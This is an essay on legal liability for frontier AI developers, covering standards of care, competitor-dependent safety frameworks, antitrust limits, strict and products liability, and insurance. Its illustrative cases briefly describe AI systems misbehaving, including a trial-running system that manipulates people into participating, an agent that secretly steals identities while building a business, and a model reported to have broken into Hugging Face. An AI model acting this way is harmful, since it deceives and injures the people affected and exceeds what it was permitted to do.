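Massachusetts offers a better comparison because its insurer priced each specialty relative to the safest group of doctors. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, reports that premiums for anaesthesiologists who followed the standards fell from five times those of the safest group to three times by July 1990. A general fall in premiums would not have changed this ratio. The insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen, but between January 1988 and February 1990 it received only two, one of which involved faulty equipment.

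These figures still do not separate the effect of the standards from that of the devices, which arrived at almost the same time. Turpin's participants agreed to use pulse oximeters and capnographs where appropriate, and doctors who volunteered for the scheme may already have been more careful. Drugs and training were improving too. Ellison Pierce, a leader of the safety campaign, wrote in APSF's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* that the causes were "hotly debated" and that nobody might ever know them precisely. He gave considerable credit to the standards and the devices together.

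A large trial also failed to show that the pulse oximeter, the most celebrated device, saved lives. Researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without one. Doctors detected more episodes of low oxygen with the device, but complications and deaths in hospital were no less common. However, the trial was too small to show whether the device prevents deaths from anaesthesia, because at a rate of one in 10,000, only about two of its patients would have died from that cause.

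The standards probably made good practice more uniform, and did so faster than persuasion alone would have. The rule that someone must stay in the room needed no new equipment, so any lives it saved were due to the standards. Much of the remaining improvement probably came from the devices, but nobody has a reliable way to separate their effect from that of the standards.

Fetal and anaesthesia monitoring both spread under pressure from lawsuits, before good trials had been done. Unlike the obstetricians, the anaesthesiologists began with records of actual accidents and chose precautions against their causes. False alarms were also less serious in anaesthesia, because an anaesthesiologist could usually check the patient in seconds, while an obstetrician might perform a caesarean. AI developers face a similar difference when choosing between precautions. If a conversation is flagged by mistake,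 asking an employee to look at it does less harm than sending the police to the user's home.

### Frakes's study of medical standards

Neither story clearly shows that changing the law changes what people do. The economist and law professor Michael Frakes found a better test in a 2013 study in the *American Economic Review*. American states once judged doctors by local customs, partly to protect rural doctors who had little contact with new methods. Many states switched to a national standard at different times over several decades.

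Frakes used hospital records from 1977 to 2005 to measure how far each state's use of certain treatments and tests, such as caesareans and heart procedures, differed from the national rate. He then compared how that gap changed in states that switched and, over the same years, in states that did not. Because states switched at different times, a nationwide trend in medicine could not easily explain the result.

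After a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its rate and the national one shrank by 30% to 50%. If the national caesarean rate was 25% and a state's was 15%, for example, the state's rate would rise to between 18% and 20%. A state that started at 35% would fall by a similar amount. Frakes found no corresponding change in patients' health.

In a follow-up, *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), Frakes and colleagues found that local surgery rates also moved towards national ones, especially in rural counties. Frakes and Jena found that reforms such as caps on damages had little effect on the quality of care, but doctors seemed to respond more when the law changed the clinical standard itself.

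This is good evidence that professionals follow the content of a legal standard, at least when it specifies whose practice to copy. It is much weaker evidence that copying makes anyone safer, because patients' health did not change when their treatments did. If a court told AI developers to match their competitors, their safety programmes might become very similar, whether or not they were good. There are also far fewer frontier developers than doctors, so a single company could shift the average that the others have to match.

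### How the standard falls

Gibson mentions only briefly that the loop can also lower the standard of care. Frontier AI has the conditions for this, because some precautions are very expensive and many victims would struggle to win lawsuits.

In the invented example, delaying a release costs $400 million, which is worthwhile if an attack would do $1 trillion of harm. A developer that skips the delay faces a 0.2% yearly chance of such an attack, an expected loss of $2 billion. Suppose the developer could pay in full, but victims would win only 15% of the time because causation is hard to prove. Its expected damages would be $300 million, less than the $400 million cost of the delay, so skipping the delay saves money. If every rival skips the delay for the same reason, the next defendant can tell the jury that nobody delays. That lowers the victims' chances further and makes delaying even less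 attractive.

The first company to take an expensive precaution bears costs that its rivals avoid, and it may lose customers to a competitor that releases sooner. It also provides evidence that the precaution is practical, which a plaintiff can use against the company if it later stops taking the precaution. A company may accept these disadvantages if it expects others to follow, but it has good reason to wait if it expects to be alone.

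Settlements slow any correction to the standard of care. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI was settled, so no court decided what the company should have done differently. Anaesthesiologists partly solved this problem by studying insurers' files. Islam and Auerbach describe an analysis of 1,175 closed claims, from which researchers concluded that pulse oximetry and capnography together could be expected to help prevent deaths and injuries. A similar collection of AI claims, with names removed, would let other developers learn from cases that never reached a verdict.

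### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Some developers' policies explicitly allow the standard to fall. When OpenAI announced Version 2 of its framework in April 2025, it said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Any adjustment would require OpenAI to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

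Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, had a similar clause. If another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3 replaced that policy in February 2026 and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

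A threshold can depend on rivals' models even if it doesn't mention them. Meta's threshold, for example, requires that its model "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, which may no longer be true once a rival has released a model that enables the same scenario. OpenAI's biology threshold is more stable because its baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind similarly measures added harm in its biology threshold against a baseline without generative AI.

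A serious argument for these clauses is that if criminals can already use an unprotected model, a second company may prevent little harm by protecting its own. But the same argument can lead every company in an industry to leave its model unprotected. Suppose two developers sell similar models, and a filter would cost each of them $20 million a year. The yearly chance of a $10 billion attack depends on how many of them use the filter.

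| Developers using a filter | Yearly chance of an attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1% | $10 million |
| One | 0.5% | $50 million |
| Neither | 0.6% | $60 million |

If both companies have filters, the first to remove its filter saves $20 million but adds $40 million of expected loss, which is plainly negligent under the Hand formula. The second can then save $20 million by removing its own filter, adding only $10 million of expected loss. Once both filters are gone, restoring one alone would cost $20 million and prevent only $10 million of loss, so each company can defend itself by citing the other's missing filter. Yet restoring both would cost $40 million and prevent $50 million of loss.

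A court can avoid this result by asking what each developer should do if the others were also taking reasonable care. It has some reason to do so, since otherwise one company's negligence would excuse everyone else's. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows the decline but does not stop it, because if OpenAI stays only slightly ahead of the worst company, its safeguards still fall when that company's do.

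### What developers and researchers can do

A developer can raise the standard by publishing enough detail for others to copy a precaution, including what it cost and how often it failed. Anthropic's account of its alignment training, discussed earlier, reported each method's results and how much data it needed. Such details are more useful to an expert witness than a promise to train models responsibly, because they help show that a rival could have afforded the same method.

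Researchers can test a precaution before it becomes customary. The fetal monitoring trials came too late, after hospitals had bought the machines and lawyers had learned to ask about the recordings. Studies of AI safeguards should report false alarms and lost usefulness as well as successes. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of intensive care in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72% of the alarms called for no change in treatment. A misuse detector could overwhelm the staff who review its alerts in the same way.

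### What standards bodies can do

A standards body can collect scattered practices into one text that an expert can cite. Hurwitz and Lu note that contracts, insurance or government purchasing can make a voluntary standard effectively mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several leading developers founded in 2023, says its top priority is to identify best practices and support safety standards.

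Such a text can become very specific, as it has in aviation. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life so that regulators can audit it. Kierans and colleagues argue that this helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability.

But the bodies best placed to write strict standards may be afraid to. Eichhorn thinks the ASA is very unlikely to issue new detailed "standards of care", partly because of the enormous legal consequences. It now publishes "practice parameters" after long reviews of the evidence. These reviews guard against another case like the fetal monitor, but AI may change too fast for standards bodies to wait for them. A body could instead require a few cheap precautions and label the rest provisional, as the ASA did in 1986 when it required someone to be in the room but only encouraged the use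 of oximeters.

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, leads it. A Restatement would mainly organise existing decisions, and courts have decided so few AI cases that the Institute is writing "Principles" instead. Principles can recommend what the law should become. They could suggest how much weight a judge should give to a developer's framework or to its competitors' practices. A draft becomes the Institute's official position only after its Council and members approve it, and even then courts don't have to follow it.

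### What insurers can do

Insurers can reward a precaution long before a court requires it. In Massachusetts, anaesthesiologists who agreed to follow the standards received discounts of 15% or 20%, depending on the type of policy. A Texas insurer offered 6% in 1987 and had raised this to 25% by 1990. A Louisiana insurer made pulse oximeters a condition of its cover. For a frontier developer paying $100 million a year in premiums, a 20% discount would save $20 million a year, which could fund the misuse filter in the invented example.

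Discounts may not always be necessary. Turpin reports that a Colorado insurer published guidelines without requiring doctors to follow them or paying them to comply, and claims still fell. The insurer credited the guidelines, but doctors there had access to the same new devices as doctors elsewhere, which may also have reduced claims.

Good records may also reduce a company's exposure to liability and make insurance easier to obtain. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk can do both.

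AI insurers have a harder job than medical insurers did. Harvard's insurer could study a decade of accidents in over a million operations, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk may refuse to cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion may worry a developer, but the developer can't learn from it which precaution to take, as it could from a discount.

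### What lawmakers and plaintiffs can do

Lawmakers can stop a standard from falling by setting a fixed minimum. Gibson observes that a speed limit of 55 stays at 55 even if everyone drives at 70. California's SB 53 only partly sets such a minimum, because developers can weaken their frameworks if they publish and explain the change. The explanation at least gives a future plaintiff a dated record of the decision.

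A law that compares companies with each other can raise or lower the standard of care. SB 1047's comparison of safety protocols would have encouraged companies with weaker protocols to improve them, but it would also have made a weak protocol easier to defend if all the protocols were weak. Certification carries a similar risk if certifiers copy what their clients already do.

Plaintiffs can change practice without winning a verdict. Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. A year later, while the suit was still pending, the company announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and other families were also pressing the company, so Garcia's suit was not the only cause. But the decision gave later plaintiffs an example of a restriction that a chatbot company had found practical.

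Plaintiffs who settle can also ask the company to make safety changes and describe them publicly. The description would give other developers some of the guidance that a verdict rarely provides. But the company may offer more money to keep the changes confidential, and the plaintiff's lawyer has to put the client's interests ahead of informing other developers.

### Antitrust limits on agreements between rivals

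The two developers in the table would both be better off agreeing to restore their filters, at least if they had to pay for the harm. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

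Under antitrust law, safety alone does not justify an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society had banned members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. A pact between AI developers to delay their next models for six months would face the same difficulty, because it would limit what customers could buy. The developers would have to show that the pact helped competition, for example by making customers more willing to trust AI products.

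An agreement on technical standards is usually safer, since standards can help buyers compare products. But Hurwitz and Lu warn that standards can also stifle competition by coordinating rivals' conduct and keeping out other technologies. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that they had no immunity from antitrust law. Large AI developers could similarly abuse a safety standard by making it require an expensive procedure that does little for safety and that smaller rivals cannot afford.

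Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. If AI developers agreed not to test beyond a stated minimum, their agreement could be challenged on the same grounds. In a negligence suit, it would also defeat the argument that the industry's custom reflected the independent judgement of several careful companies.

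These antitrust limits will matter when the companies that signed the White House accord meet to set safety standards. Sharing information about a newly discovered attack carries little risk if they leave out prices and release dates. Agreeing on a minimum set of tests is riskier, but defensible if smaller developers can take part and every company stays free to do more. Agreeing to delay a release is the riskiest. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not bind private plaintiffs. A 2004 federal law limits the antitrust exposure of standards organisations, but it does not protect the companies that take part in them. If legislators want developers to delay the release of dangerous models together, the safest course is to require the delay by federal statute.

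## What a negligence standard cannot do, and the alternatives

Even a strict standard of care changes a developer's behaviour only if the developer expects to pay for falling below it. After some of the worst accidents, the developer would pay for only a fraction of the harm, because the harm would exceed everything it owns. In other cases, victims could not prove what went wrong, or would win only years later. Liability can also give a developer a reason not to find out how dangerous its models are.

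### Harms larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that companies take too little care when they could not pay for all the harm they might cause, and that this problem tends to be worse under strict liability than under negligence.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. A precaution that halves the chance would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year.

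Under strict liability, a catastrophe ruins the developer whether or not it took the precaution, so halving the chance of a catastrophe saves it only $500 million a year. Under negligence, taking the precaution can free the developer from liability and save it the full $1 billion.

| Yearly cost of the precaution | Expected harm it prevents | Would the developer buy it under strict liability? | Under negligence? |
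|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $800 million | $5 billion | No | Yes |
| $2 billion | $5 billion | No | No |

The precaution is worth taking at all three prices, but at $2 billion neither rule gives the developer a financial reason to take it.

Ramakrishnan argues that the difference between the rules favors negligence. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion, but the release that risks the larger disaster is more profitable. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence it has some reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find it not liable.

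This advantage depends on juries excusing careful developers. If jurors would wrongly blame a careful developer half the time, as they might after thousands of deaths, the precaution in the table would save the developer $750 million. That is less than its $800 million cost, so the developer would no longer pay for it.

Liability's effect on a company also depends on the company's own estimate of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the developers keenest to release their models may be the ones that wrongly believe their models are safest.

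### Proof and delay

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies make the important design and safety decisions internally.

Victims can see more than this suggests, because in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, including emails and test results. The court also does not have to work out why a model's weights produced a harmful answer. Ramakrishnan notes that in cases about ordinary cars, courts look at the maker's policies, its decision to sell and the car model's accident rate, and they could do the same for AI.

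Finding someone to explain the documents may be harder. Many independent evaluators used to work for frontier developers, and some probably still own shares in them. Their organisations also depend on developers for access to models, so evaluators have good reason not to testify for a plaintiff.

Courts sometimes relax the rules on causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back to search for a missing sailor after learning of his absence more than five hours after he was last seen. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the shipowner still had to pay full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused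 it. Such rulings could help the victims in the first section's example, where delaying the release would have stopped only half of the remaining attacks.

None of this helps a victim who does not know whom to sue. Someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Even the developer may not know at first that its model was involved. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its model had broken into Hugging Face, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

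Lawsuits are also slow. Developers release new models every few months, so a verdict after five years would concern a model that few people still use. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of a long and expensive lawsuit can influence a company well before any verdict. But the wait is dangerous if the company expects to lose everything. Ramakrishnan fears that such a developer would "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment.

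### Unclear standards

Craswell and Calfee found that a vague standard can produce either too much care or too little. The outcome depends partly on how strict a company expects juries to be and on how much protection extra care would give it in court.

In this invented example, moderate testing is best for society because it has the lowest total of testing cost and expected harm, $80 million. The percentages are the chances that a jury would find the company careless after an accident.

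| Testing | Cost | Expected harm | Company's total cost with demanding juries | With lenient juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | None | $100 million | $100 million (100%) | $30 million (30%) |
| Moderate | $30 million | $50 million | $55 million (50%) | $40 million (20%) |
| Heavy | $45 million | $40 million | $49 million (10%) | $49 million (10%) |

A company tests too much if it expects demanding juries and too little if it expects lenient ones. Doubling the damages would lead a company that tests too little to test moderately, but would give one that tests too much even more reason to do so. A legislature would need to know which mistake developers were making before it changed the damages.

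### The incentive not to investigate

Ramakrishnan is most disturbed that liability can discourage developers from studying their own models. Suppose a developer's researchers write a report concluding that its chatbot makes some users' delusions worse. If a victim sues, the developer has to hand over the report in discovery. The report shows that the danger was foreseeable and helps prove that the chatbot caused the injury. It may also expose the company to punitive damages, extra money that a court can award to punish outrageous conduct, including reckless indifference to others' rights. A developer that never studied the question has no such report to hand over.

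It can therefore be cheaper for a developer not to find out whether its product has a fault. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot has this fault, and a $5 million study would settle the question. If the fault exists, it will do $100 million of harm, which a $60 million fix would prevent. The study is worth its cost because it offers a 20% chance of saving a net $40 million, an expected saving of $8 million.

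For the company, however, running the study and fixing any fault costs $17 million on average. If it doesn't run the study, victims will find it hard to prove their case. If they would win 30% of the time, the company's expected damages are only $6 million, so it saves $11 million by not running the study.

Negligence law partly addresses this by holding a company to what a reasonable company would have known. If victims could always show that skipping the study was careless, the company's expected damages would be $20 million, and running the study would be cheaper. This works for familiar dangers such as biological weapons, which all the leading developers say they test for, but it works badly for a danger that nobody outside the company has thought of. A plaintiff would struggle to show that a reasonable developer would have looked for it. Society depends on frontier developers to find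 these unfamiliar dangers, because few others have the models and expertise.

Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive. But American regulators can order chemical companies to test their products, and they can investigate car makers and demand recalls. They have few such powers over frontier developers.

Liability can also influence how a company releases a model. If criminals use a closed model, the developer's records may show what they did with it, but if they download an open one, victims may never be able to prove which model was used. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore prefer an open release even when it is more dangerous. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence limits this effect, because a jury could find that releasing the model openly was itself careless.

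Developers do publish a lot of unflattering research. Anthropic reported its models' break-ins, for example, and OpenAI reported its finding about biological threats, so fear of lawsuits does not always stop them. A company may care more about its reputation with staff and regulators, and a good record of testing also helps it in court. But nobody outside these companies can count the studies they decided not to run. Abolishing liability would not solve the problem either, since bad findings also frighten customers and investors.

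Some companies try to avoid the dilemma by running sensitive investigations through their lawyers, because plaintiffs usually cannot obtain a lawyer's confidential advice. This protection is unreliable. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court reasoned that the bank would have wanted a similar one anyway. Lawyers who fear such an order may tell investigators to write less down, or may keep the report from engineers who need it.

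### Rewarding companies that look

Reporting duties, the most obvious remedy, apply only to what a company already knows. A law that requires developers to report every fault they find, without requiring them to look for any, gives them another reason not to look. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document their models' risks. Alternatively, a legislature could declare that such investigation and documentation count as evidence of reasonable care.

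Another approach is to limit the use of safety research in court. American law already does this in other fields. Lawyers in a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's official report on a plane crash, although they can use the facts its investigators gathered. A 2005 federal law similarly protects the safety analyses that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations, but not patients' medical records.

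A complete ban on using AI safety research as evidence would go too far. In the chatbot example, the developer could spend $5 million on the study, ignore a bad result and still expect to pay only $6 million in damages. That would cost less than running the study and fixing the fault, but skipping the study would cost even less. The ban would remove a penalty for running the study without giving the developer a reason to run it, and it would take away the victims' best evidence. A narrower rule could protect reports that a developer shares with an independent safety body, while still allowing raw test results as evidence and removing the protection if the developer ignored a serious warning.

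Ramakrishnan suggests penalising ignorance instead. A developer that loses a negligence suit would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, its directors and senior managers could be personally liable for not having hired such experts. He also suggests penalising a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a specific precaution that at least one comparable rival used, if that precaution might well have prevented the catastrophe.

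These penalties would have to be large. In the chatbot example, the chance that the fault exists and victims win is only 6%, so the extra damages would need to exceed about $183 million, on top of the ordinary $100 million, before the study became cheaper than skipping it. The penalties would also do little to deter a developer that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway, which is presumably why he would make managers liable too.

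### How the alternatives compare

The main alternatives to ordinary negligence each help with some of these problems. The table compares each of them with ordinary negligence.

| | Harm beyond the company's assets | Proof | Delay | Unclear standard | Reason not to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Often worse | Easier, but victims must still prove causation | Somewhat better | Mostly avoids the problem | Better if victims can prove causation |
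| Products liability | Little change | Often easier | Little change | Remains | Depends on rules about records |
| Malfunction rule | Little change | Easier for obvious failures | Somewhat better | Clearer for obvious failures | Little change |
| Compulsory insurance | Better, up to the limit of the policy | No change | Premiums can change quickly | Insurers can set conditions | Better if insurers require tests |
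| Regulation before release | Better | No victim needed | Can act before an accident | Depends on the rules | Better if regulators can order tests |

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule suits every use of AI, and that some harms call for negligence, others for products liability, strict liability or special legislation.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

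In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, two activities for which the law already imposes strict liability.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a capable model. If those techniques are not good enough, a developer could use all of them and still owe nothing for the harm its model causes.

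Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. In *Raine*, for instance, OpenAI said it had tested the model thoroughly. He is probably right that a jury could hold a developer liable for a reckless release. But if a release was reasonable and someone is injured anyway, the victim bears the loss under a negligence standard, so Weil's objection still applies.

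Courts may be reluctant to adopt Weil's rule themselves. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil says that frontier AI clearly meets the second condition because training requires so much computing power. He expects courts to focus on the first. Ramakrishnan answers that dangerous capabilities will soon be common, and that courts usually impose strict liability on users of a dangerous item rather than on sellers. Porcaro supports strict liability but acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied it to risks of physical harm, whereas many AI hacks would cause only financial loss or data theft.

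A legislature could ignore these limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026, declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. It makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
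- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

The deaths and injuries may come from a single event, or from all of one developer's models over 12 months. A hundred separate deaths in a year could qualify if the victims' families could prove that the developer's models caused them. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount, but unaffiliated businesses that used the model would not be liable under the bill. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.

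The bill removes the need to prove carelessness when a disaster is large enough, and leaves ordinary negligence in place for smaller harms. Illinois's abandoned SB 3444 would have done the opposite, protecting developers from liability for carelessness in large disasters. But the bill does not require insurance, so a developer worth $100 billion could still pay only a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. Sharing liability among developers would help only if several had contributed to the same model.

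Strict liability can also strengthen the incentive to investigate. In the chatbot example, a developer that always had to pay for the harm would expect to lose $20 million by not investigating, so it would run the $5 million study. Ramakrishnan objects that victims must still prove causation, and the study might be their best evidence. If they could prove causation only 30% of the time without the study, the developer would again save money by not running it.

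### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would bear all the harm from its models but receive only part of the benefit. For example, a free medical chatbot might earn its developer $20 million a year from advertising and bring the public another $200 million of benefit that the developer cannot charge for, while its mistakes do $50 million of harm even with reasonable care. The chatbot would be worth a net $170 million a year to society, but under strict liability the developer would lose $30 million by offering it and would probably withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer would not be liable for harm that occurs despite reasonable care, so it would keep the chatbot running.

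The same pressure affects individual answers. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it might train the model to refuse such questions, though most people who ask them have good reasons. Similarly, some vaccine makers left the market or cut production because of their exposure to lawsuits.

Weil replies that if AI is worth more than the harm it does, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for that harm through higher prices. This is a good answer for benefits that customers would pay for, and he proposes government subsidies for the others. Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies can be precise enough, because a developer with a general grant would still save money by refusing to answer a useful but risky question.

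This argument for negligence is strongest for everyday services such as medical advice. It is weaker against the institute's bill, which covers only catastrophes. But even strict liability limited to catastrophes could discourage a developer from releasing a hacking model that helps defenders more than attackers. How much that matters depends on how many defenders would otherwise go without such tools.

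### Damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. He proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for the catastrophic risk that its system's behaviour revealed.

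The idea works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can deter harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable harm, but with ten, only up to ten times. Deterring a developer worth $100 billion from risking $1 trillion in harm would therefore require at least ten near misses per catastrophe, each leading to damages that take everything the developer has.

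American courts would be unlikely to award such sums. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for the actual injury. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, acknowledges that current law greatly restricts punitive damages and that courts or legislatures would have to change it. Some near misses, like the attacks during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, injure nobody, so no one could sue over them. A developer that could owe billions of dollars for a near miss would also have a powerful reason to avoid discovering one.

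### Products liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill, would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would decide whether a model was defective by considering the developer's testing and safeguards, and whether people could realistically control the model. A jury considers much the same things in a negligence case.

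The bill's most useful provision would require developers to keep records of their tests, safeguards and incidents for at least six years after releasing a model. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. This would help victims prove their cases, and a developer could not benefit from having skipped a test.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would also let people and state attorneys general sue AI developers under products liability principles.

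The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI. A victim does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume that a product was defective if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. Companies can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict that defence. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business would need another kind of claim if an AI model damaged its computers.

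Products liability usually covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan points out that American products liability law would therefore not cover a model that escaped during internal use, stolen weights, or many non-commercial open releases. A negligence claim could cover all of these. Products liability also directs the jury's attention to the product's design, and a model may have no defect even when employees carelessly overlooked signs that a customer was planning an attack.

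The focus on buyers' expectations can hurt bystanders too. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a fertiliser maker, alleging that its product had been used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected their claim partly because they had not shown that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. People injured by a criminal's use of an AI model could face the same argument.

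### The malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan would rather keep negligence and make it easier to prove in obvious cases. He builds on the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell on a man from an upper window of an English shop. He could not say who had dropped it or how, but the court let him win because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody is careless.

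Under the proposed rule, a plaintiff could reach the jury by showing only that the model clearly malfunctioned, for example by urging a user to kill himself. The jury could then infer that the developer was careless, and the developer could answer with evidence of its testing and safeguards. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. A plausible but mistaken medical diagnosis would not count as a malfunction, so the rule would put less pressure on useful services than strict liability.

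One possible definition of a malfunction is behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. Another is behaviour that violates a clear public expectation of safety. Ramakrishnan also considers defining a malfunction as something the developer specifically intended the model not to do.

That last definition is open to an objection that *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld 2026) makes to a similar test in products liability. Developers often give safety systems goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so every failure departs from what the developer intended, however well it designed the system. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" because it penalises companies for adding safety measures. The tax would be smaller under Ramakrishnan's rule, since a careful developer could still win, but a definition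 based on crimes or public expectations would avoid most of the problem.

If victims needed less evidence, they might also uncover less about how companies work. Ramakrishnan thinks the loss would be small, because victims would still have reason to look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, which can increase damages. The Raine family, for example, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

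Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that uses a similar test but imposes stricter liability. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if a human would be liable for doing the same, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the theft or could have foreseen it. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the developer could avoid paying by showing that it had been careful.

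### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. In the example of the $1 trillion catastrophe, full insurance against a 1% risk would cost at least $10 billion a year. A precaution that halved the risk should cut the premium by $5 billion, so the developer would take the precaution even if it cost $2 billion. Insurance could therefore correct the insolvency problem if the insurer could measure the risk and check the precaution.

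No insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss, and requiring developers to carry less coverage might do little to make them more careful. A developer worth $100 billion already has a reason to avoid the first $100 billion of damages, so requiring it to carry $20 billion of insurance would mainly help victims get compensated. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may be less able or willing to supervise their customers than supporters of mandatory insurance hope.

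The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents, offers one model. Reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and the law caps their liability. A similar fund would give each AI developer a financial stake in its rivals' safety. But Weil argues that the cap makes sense only if the main purpose is compensation, since it removes the incentive to prevent damage above the cap.

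### Regulation before release

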